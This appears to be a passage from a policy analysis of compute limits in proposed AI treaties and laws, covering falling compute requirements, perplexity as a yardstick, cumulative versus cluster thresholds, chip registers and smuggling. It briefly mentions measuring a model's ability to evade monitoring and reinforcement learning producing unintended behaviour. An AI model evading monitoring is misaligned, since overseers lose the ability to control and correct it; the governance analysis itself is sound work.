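This result might support the case for a fixed limit. If better algorithms mainly benefit very large runs, people restricted to less than 10^24 FLOP will gain less from them, and the limit can fall more slowly. But 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times more than 10^16, so the small runs are weak evidence about what happens just below the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers facing a long-term shortage of compute might concentrate on making better use of small training runs. An agreement would create that shortage, so past trends might underestimate progress below the limit.

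### How an agreement could keep up

The simplest response to falling requirements is to revise the limit. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agreement's technical body change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. Thirty days is quick enough, because if requirements fall threefold a year, the limit needs to fall by only about 9% a month. The weak point is the approval, because the United States and China would each have a veto, and either might prefer the higher limit. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a majority of a fifteen-member council decides, so no single country could block a change.

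However, the limit can't be lowered forever. Each threefold cut also reduces the size of the cluster that inspectors must find by a factor of three, and after enough cuts ordinary consumer computers would be large enough to count. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at that point.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes training more efficient, because progress in algorithms would otherwise replace the progress that the limit prevents. They think such a ban would normally be a bad idea but see no alternative. They believe enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only methods from an approved list. These measures could slow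 the steady improvements that come from thousands of published papers, but they offer less protection against a single secret discovery on the scale of the transformer, which might come with little warning.

A ban on human research may also be too narrow. Tadepalli models whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. This happens in 49% of the simulations, and the result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. The model covers only the inference compute that runs the automated researchers and leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the figure is not a forecast for a world with strict training limits. But it suggests that permitted inference could help lower the compute requirement, and inspectors looking for large training runs might miss this.

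### Capability without a large training run

The analogy with plutonium is also limited because every bomb requires fissile material, while a developer can obtain a capable model with little training compute.

Post-training is one way to do this. It often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. The cap of 10^23 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' proposal covers post-training, but as worded it applies to each run separately. Someone could carry out ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, each within the limit, and use 9 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which resembles a protracted diversion. The drafters could prevent this by counting all the compute ever used on a model and its predecessors, though they would need reliable records of where each model came from.

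In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and only that fraction appears in the developer's accounts. A developer can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. A limit on training compute does not cover this extra compute. Scher and colleagues mention this trend as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs.

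A thief can obtain the result of the largest training run without using any training compute, by copying the file that contains the finished model's weights. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be stealing a finished bomb that the thief could then duplicate without more fissile material.

Defenders of compute limits can answer that all these shortcuts except reinforcement learning depend on an existing strong model. If nobody has trained a dangerous model, there is none to steal or distil. This argument was better in 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Each stronger model since then gives a cheat a better starting point. A sensible SQ would therefore depend on the best model the cheat can obtain, and would be much smaller for someone who already has that model's weights than for someone starting from nothing.

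### Perplexity as a yardstick

Since compute is only a proxy for capability, some developers have proposed measuring something closer to capability itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay on 22 November with the company's own measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5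 and scores below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These must be losses or some other rescaled figure, because perplexity is never below 1.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass them until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

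A limit on loss is attractive for an accounting system because it takes into account better methods of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a new algorithm gives the same loss with a third of the compute, a FLOP limit becomes three times too generous, but a limit on loss doesn't need to change. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

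Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

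Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. The remaining objection is that if a limit restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended.

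Ivanov tried to measure the size of the gap using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. By this estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range for the remaining speed of about a third to three quarters of the original. Ivanov doubts whether the result would carry over to the leading closed models, especially if a cap made post-training the only way to improve them. But the result suggests that a limit on loss would also need regular tightening.

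Kaplan would track a model's loss, its overall capability after training, and its ability to evade monitoring, as well as how much AI speeds up AI research. These measurements are closer to what an agreement is meant to prevent than any number of FLOP. But inspectors can only make them on a model that someone shows them. If a model is secret, inspectors can still look for the chips needed to train it.

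Capability tests could instead help set the compute limit by supplying a better value of C in the formula above. If a monitored developer matched an older model's capability with a third of the compute, the drafters would know to cut the limit to a third. Developers who wanted a higher limit would have a reason to make their methods look less efficient than they are, so inspectors would need access to the weights and would have to run the tests themselves.

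## Limits on total training compute and limits on cluster size

Once the drafters have chosen an amount of compute, they need a rule that inspectors can apply. A cumulative threshold applies to a model if its developer uses more than a set number of FLOP to train it. A cluster threshold applies to a group of connected chips that can perform more than a set number of FLOP per second, whatever the owner does with them. The cumulative threshold tracks the danger more closely, but the cluster threshold is much easier to check. Most of the laws passed so far use only a cumulative threshold, while three of the four treaty proposals with numerical limits use both.

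### What an inspector can see

The total compute behind a model exists only in records. A chip in a rack does not show how many operations it has performed for a particular model, and the finished weights are not much more help. The usual rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. With 40 billion weights and 4 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^24. With 40 trillion tokens it would be almost ten times over the limit, but the file of weights would be exactly the same size.

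An inspector can make a second estimate from the hardware. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need 28 days for the smaller of these two runs. If the developer's logs show the cluster working on the model for 60 days, the developer would have to explain the extra 32 days. But both the logs and the token count come from the developer, and somebody training a model in secret would not provide them.

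A cumulative threshold can still give inspectors some warning, provided somebody reports the run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists as one advantage of compute thresholds that developers can estimate a run's compute before they start. The law can therefore require notice in advance. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP before any run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

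With a cluster threshold, inspectors can count chips, identify their type and follow the cables before any training begins. The same draft would have each country keep a register of its larger clusters, updated at least every 90 days, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Anyone who keeps more chips than the threshold allows in an undeclared building breaks the rule, even if the chips have not been installed.

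A drawback of limiting cluster size is that most large clusters have lawful uses. According to the law journal article, the compute used to run a popular model can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A cluster threshold would therefore cover many data centres that only answer users' questions, and their owners would face inspections because the chips could be used for training.

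### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure with a compute threshold, and it set limits for both training compute and cluster size. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. These were interim figures, which the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace and then keep up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

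The order left a gap in the cluster threshold by not specifying a number format. An owner who counted 16-bit operations would reach 10^20 per second with about 101,000 H100s. Counting 8-bit operations halves that number, and using the manufacturer's figures with sparsity halves it again, to about 25,000. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's operations per second, without sparsity, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, but each counts for half as much, so the score stays the same.

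The main laws since then have only cumulative thresholds:

| Rule | Total compute | Does later training count? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | The order does not specify | No longer in force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 or more creates another covered model | Never became law (governor's veto, 2024) |
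| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Yes, including reinforcement learning | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Follows California's definition | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These rules impose duties on developers of models that exceed the threshold, but don't ban the models. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer then has duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California requires developers to publish information about their frontier models and report critical safety incidents, and large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law journal article recommends that governments use compute thresholds this way, to select models for closer examination. A threshold used for that purpose can be rough, but a treaty that bans everything above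 its threshold needs a more precise one and gives developers a much stronger reason to get around it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment defines a "large frontier developer" by revenue instead of compute. California's revenue threshold is $500 million a year. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than training compute, but a revenue threshold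 would not work in a treaty, because a secret government project has no revenue.

Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. Two House members, with colleagues from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It again used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by rule (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) lists three competing proposals as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. The last would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could presumably set thresholds for total training compute or cluster size without another law. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

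American lawmakers have kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold for more than three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026, and these laws would not cover it. California at least requires an annual review, starting by January 2027. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reviewers must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, and must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. A cumulative threshold does reasonably well on the first criterion but badly on the second.

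### Dividing a run into stages

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but stops at 9 × 10^25, saves the model, and trains it with another 6 × 10^25 a month later. Developers save copies during training anyway, so the interruption does little more than delay the run. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP then applies only if the law adds the two stages together.

Executive Order 14110 based its threshold on the computing power used to train a model but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The law journal article notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. A developer could therefore have argued that fine-tuning did not count.

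SB 1047's fine-tuning rule would not clearly have solved this problem. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applies to fine-tuning "a covered model". The model in the example is not yet covered when the second stage begins, because it has used only 9 × 10^25 operations. For the rule to apply, the developer would also have to count the second stage as fine-tuning rather than as more of the original training, and the bill's opponents could have disputed that in court for a long time.

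SB 53 counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. There may still be a gap when different companies carry out the stages. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 6 × 10^25, the result looks like a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, though a court might well disagree. A government could exploit a similar gap in a treaty by giving each stage to a different institute, so the count has to follow the model from one owner to the next.

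The EU's count is the broadest. As quoted in the law journal article, it covers the "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, with synthetic data generation as one example. Generating synthetic data means running a model to produce training text, so the EU also counts some inference. This makes it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold while reaching a high capability by, for instance, training on a stronger model's answers. An inspector therefore needs records of far more than the training run.

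Scher and colleagues' limits apply to each run separately. Every run above their lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP needs approval, which gives inspectors a chance to notice a series of runs on the same model. But 101 successive runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP would add up to about 10^24 FLOP without being reported. The draft defines a training run as any "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", so inspectors could argue that the whole series is one run. It would be better to state this explicitly in the text.

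The draft's cluster threshold limits how fast unmonitored training can proceed, because it requires any set of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Dividing up the training may hide it from the cumulative threshold, but the 101 runs would still take five years in total on the largest unmonitored cluster at 40% utilisation.

### The time window between the two limits

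That five-year figure comes from dividing the limit on total compute by the limit on capacity:

time window = total limit ÷ (rate limit × utilisation).

Dividing the limit on total training compute by the limit on cluster size, measured in operations per second, gives the shortest time in which a cluster just within the second limit can reach the first. Under the thresholds in Executive Order 14110, a cluster running at full rate would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list the corresponding pairs of limits in the treaty proposals, including rate limits from Aguirre and from Miotti and colleagues.

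| Pair of thresholds | Total limit | Rate limit | Window at full rate | Window at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10^26 | 10^20 per second | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^27 | 10^20 per second | 116 days | 289 days |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^25 | 10^18 per second | 116 days | 289 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10^27 | 10^19 per second | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
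| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10^25 | 10^17 per second | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10^24 | 16 H100s | 2 years | 5 years |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 | 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 18 days |

The full-rate column is safer for planning, even though no training run reaches 100% utilisation. If the treaty measures a cluster's capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, a cheat who trains in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation gets as many operations per second as a 16-bit run at full rate. Scher and colleagues get their figure of two years from exactly these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic.

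For clusters that inspectors visit, the time a cluster needs to reach the compute limit sets the longest useful gap between visits. A cluster just below the Executive Order's rate limit needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so one visit a year on an unpredictable day would have about an 8% chance of falling within the run. Under Aguirre's ban, a visit every 91 days would always fall within a run of 116 days, but if the run started just after one visit, the next would leave only 25 days to stop it. The gap between visits also has to leave time to report a violation and get a response, so monthly visits would be more sensible.

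A longer window also gives inspectors more than one chance. Suppose each visit has a 30% chance of recognising a prohibited run. Quarterly visits might catch a run of 116 days only once, for a detection probability of 30%. A run of 3.2 years would overlap with about 12 visits, and the probability would rise to

1 − 0.7^12 ≈ 99%.

This assumes that the visits are independent, but an owner whose cover story fools the first inspector may also fool the next eleven.

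Aguirre's proposal and that of Miotti and colleagues both require licences for clusters below the ban, down to a hundredth of its size, so inspectors would know which sites to visit. Scher and colleagues' window, by contrast, applies to clusters that nobody monitors. It gives the authorities two to five years to hear from a whistleblower or notice a suspicious purchase, but without regular inspections.

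Clusters inside the monitored facilities are far larger, so inspectors have much less time to detect a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP between daily visits, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to start with continuous physical access to the chips. They hope that monitoring devices can later take over much of the work.

Windows of several years also give less protection than their length suggests, because a cheat can finish sooner by delaying the start of training. Assume again that compute requirements fall threefold each year. A group with 16 H100s that starts today needs five years to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. If it waits 19 months for better methods, it can reach the same capability with 11 months of training and finish in about two and a half years. The later run would use only 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would break the limit only if the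 drafters had lowered it in the meantime.

Lowering the limit on total training compute also shortens the time a small cluster needs to reach it. After a threefold cut, 16 H100s could reach the new limit in 20 months instead of five years. To restore the five years, the drafters would have to reduce the cluster threshold to about five H100s. A successful ban on research into better algorithms would make these reductions unnecessary, which is another reason Scher and colleagues want one.

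### What counts as one cluster

A treaty that sets a limit of 16 H100s also needs to specify which chips to count together. If 100 offices with 16 H100s each operate separately, each office needs five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and none has to register. If the offices can work together as efficiently as a single cluster, their 1,600 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days.

Executive Order 14110 defined a cluster narrowly, as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 Gbit/s (billion bits per second). "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct cable between them. Since the order required both conditions, an owner might have avoided reporting by putting half the chips in a second data centre next door, or by connecting any number of chips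 with slower cables.

Scher and colleagues require only one of three conditions, so their definition is much harder to avoid. Chips count as a networked cluster if they are co-located, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owners have networked them to work on a job together.

Co-location covers chips that are not connected to each other, which makes sense because someone could connect them after the inspectors leave. In an example from Scher and colleagues, three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s, form a covered cluster of 24 chips. Two such servers do not, because they have exactly 16 chips. Inspectors can apply this test by counting the chips.

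The bandwidth condition applies to chips in different buildings. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people at home are unlikely to exceed it by accident. Inspectors can check compliance by examining the network equipment, though they may also need information from the companies that supply the connections.

The condition about joint work covers chips that cooperate over slower links. It closes the gap in principle, but inspectors can't check it by looking at the hardware alone. They have to find out what the chips are doing and which other chips they are working with, so the condition shares the main weakness of a cumulative threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that if inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part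 of a larger network. MIRI has since added a limit on the chips' total memory to make such a network more expensive.

The draft also forbids countries from breaking up clusters to escape the definition, and forbids owners of small sets of chips from rotating them between sites to defeat monitoring. The earlier version from If Anyone Builds It has the same prohibitions. They help once inspectors have delivery records or a witness. Without such evidence, inspectors cannot distinguish 16 chips moved to avoid inspection from 16 chips that have always been there.

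A broad definition burdens people who aren't cheating. If three companies each rent space for one eight-chip server in the same building, together they own a covered cluster, perhaps without knowing of one another. Scher and colleagues concede that some small owners would have to move their chips to a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely, but don't consider this very onerous because many companies already rent computing power this way.

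They chose the number 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce. In their judgement, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one, but a small company could afford several sets and a government could afford thousands.

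### Choosing one threshold or both

The best argument for a cumulative threshold is that it applies to the activity the treaty is meant to prevent. A company can run as many chips as it likes for inference or weather forecasting without approaching the limit. However, compute is only an approximate guide to danger. It predicts a model's average performance fairly well, but not when a particular ability will appear. The law journal article gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

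A limit on cluster size alone is easy to check, but a developer can train for as long as it likes on a cluster just below the limit. Above the limit, the rule either bans useful data centres or requires inspectors to monitor them, and the inspectors then need a definition of what the owners may not do. In practice, that definition would probably be a limit on total training compute.

The two thresholds work best when the cluster threshold determines which sites inspectors must monitor and the cumulative threshold limits what those sites may do. The drafters should set the cluster threshold low enough that an unmonitored site would take years to reach the cumulative threshold. An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster of 500 H100s can then act at once, without proving that anyone has trained a prohibited model.

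It matters whether a rule applies when either threshold is met or only when both are. Executive Order 14110's domestic rules required a report if either was met. For foreign customers of American cloud companies, its interim rule applied only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A customer could have escaped that rule by training on a slightly smaller cluster for a month. Requiring both reduces paperwork, but it lets a cheat escape the rule by staying below whichever threshold is easier to avoid.

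The drafters can lengthen the window by raising the total limit or lowering the cluster threshold, but the first permits more capable models and the second adds many more sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 have more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these sites contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that before excluding them.

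## Counting chips and counting chip-time

Inspectors need separate records for cluster thresholds and cumulative thresholds. To apply a cluster threshold, they need stock accounting, which tracks how many chips exist, where they are and who holds them. A cumulative threshold requires flow accounting, which tracks how the chips were used over time and compares that use with what their owners declared.

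### Two balance equations

For a data centre, a company or a whole country, the stock equation is

missing chips = opening stock + chips received − chips sent away − chips scrapped − closing count.

The equation for missing chips has the same form as the equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) in a nuclear plant. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 90,000 chips, receives 20,000, sends 6,000 to another site and scraps 4,000 that have failed. According to the books, 100,000 should remain. If a full count finds 99,200, then 800 are missing.

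At a reprocessing plant, a gap of 0.8% could easily be measurement error. But if 800 of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors can identify each one by its serial number and ask the owner about it. The explanation may be innocent, such as an unrecorded shipment. Taking the chips slowly doesn't hide the loss, because a thief who removes 67 a month leaves about 800 missing by the end of the year, the same as if they had all been taken in one night.

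A cheat therefore has to falsify the records or the hardware. The owner could leave a delivery out of the books, put dummy chips in the racks, or report working chips as scrap. False scrap reports are probably the easiest. If 4% of chips normally fail in a year, reporting 4.8% would hide 800 working chips a year at a site of this size without looking odd. Inspectors can prevent this by examining chips reported as scrap before striking their serial numbers off the list.

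The flow equation is

unexplained chip-time = available chip-time − declared work − idle time − time lost to faults.

Available chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period. If a chip stands idle for an hour, its owner can't use that hour later, but the owner can keep the results of the hours the chip does run. A hidden training job that gets an hour of chip-time every night can save the model's weights each morning and resume from them the next night, so the training accumulates.

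Inspectors also can't remeasure chip-time. An inspector who doubts a plutonium measurement can take another sample from the tank, but one who doubts what a chip was doing last March has only the records made at the time, and the chip's owner probably made most of them.

### The world's stock of chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so the best available figures are estimates. Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, updating its earlier figure of more than 15 million. It assumes that only about 16 million of them were running, because chips take perhaps three months to get from sale to operation. The other four million would be in warehouses, in lorries and at half-built data centres, where inspectors would have difficulty telling delayed chips from missing ones.

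According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure for H100-equivalents, so the numbers probably measure computing capacity.

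Inspectors count chips, but capacity varies by chip type. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. A treaty's register would therefore need both the number of chips and the capacity of each type.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound gives little reassurance, because a million H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in seven hours.

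Most of the stock is easy to attribute because few companies own it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An agreement between those two countries would cover about four fifths of that compute.

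These estimates do not track individual chips, though. Epoch AI infers each company's share from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the totals exclude Nvidia's and other vendors' unsold stock. Its *AI Chip Sales* adds that the totals include chips that owners have since retired, and that most of the sales figures have uncertainty ranges spanning a factor of about two. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the stock to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

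In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. It had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not properly subtracted them from the group of "Other" owners. An error of 5% hardly matters for a study of the industry, but a million H100-equivalents is 1,250 times the 800 that could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in a year.

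The stock has also grown a lot since the end of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total grew at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these controls depend on verifying who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. The smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how stock accounting goes wrong.

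Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The number of physical chips is about 466,000, because many were more powerful than an H100.

The figure combines a supply-side estimate and a demand-side estimate. For the supply side, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations that describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling. For the demand side, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one probably sells. The supply-side estimate has a median of 530,000 and the demand-side estimate 700,000.

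This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence for both estimates includes some of the same chips. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known, and it allows for anything from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The market evidence is thin. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

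Some of the individual cases are stock discrepancies, where fewer chips are found than were imported. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 missing. The missing chips did not necessarily go to China, and the low end of Epoch AI's range for this case is zero. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) investigates the ownership of what appears to be the same company and describes purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

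Trade statistics have a similar gap. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An IAEA accountant would call this a shipper/receiver difference. It is unusually informative because the two governments kept separate records, and a smuggler would have had to falsify both. But the statistics measure the servers' dollar value, so they can't show which chips were inside.

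In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI servers to China (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). According to Epoch AI, the indictment gives a specific figure for servers reaching China only for April and May 2025, when it alleges that $510 million worth did. It also alleges that most of the scheme's servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes a total of between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 1 December) compares five prosecutions, with allegations that include relabelled goods and companies that only looked legitimate.

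Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the smuggled chips could together perform 10^25 FLOP in about a day. They are unlikely to be in one place, since many small dealers sold them. Smuggling might also be less common under a treaty than it has been under the export controls. Dealers can advertise these chips in China because selling them there is legal, and they could hardly do so if China had signed an agreement against it. But a government that wanted to cheat could use the same brokers and shell companies without needing to advertise.

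### Following chips from the factory

A chip register would be more reliable if it recorded chips from the time they are made. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production and seven would keep a register of chip locations. In their comparison, only the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues lacks a register, but Ansari describes it as including one.

In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. By default, nobody may transfer chips outside the scheme, and any factory that inspectors can't track has to stop production. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that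 sits beside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Stock accounting has something like measurement error only at the chip factory, because some of the chips on every wafer are defective and the share varies. Suppose a factory makes a million chips and 20% are defective. If it reports 20.1%, it can keep 1,000 good chips off the register. Inspectors could watch the factory destroy its rejects, and could compare its output with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, since each chip of a given type needs the same amount.

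After the chip leaves the factory, every transfer should produce two entries, one from the sender and one from the recipient. If one is missing, inspectors know which shipment to ask about and roughly when the chip disappeared. From the Malaysian trade figures, they would know only that about $3 billion of servers had gone missing over two years.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, would adapt the physical inventory listing for data centres. Nuclear facilities use this listing to itemise all their material for the IAEA. The AI version would cover all the hardware in use, including chips, memory, servers, and networking and cooling equipment. Listing the networking equipment would help inspectors judge which chips can work together. Operators would send the list to the inspecting body in confidence. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low,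 mainly because no body has the power to demand such a list. A treaty would create one, so this objection is about how likely a treaty is.

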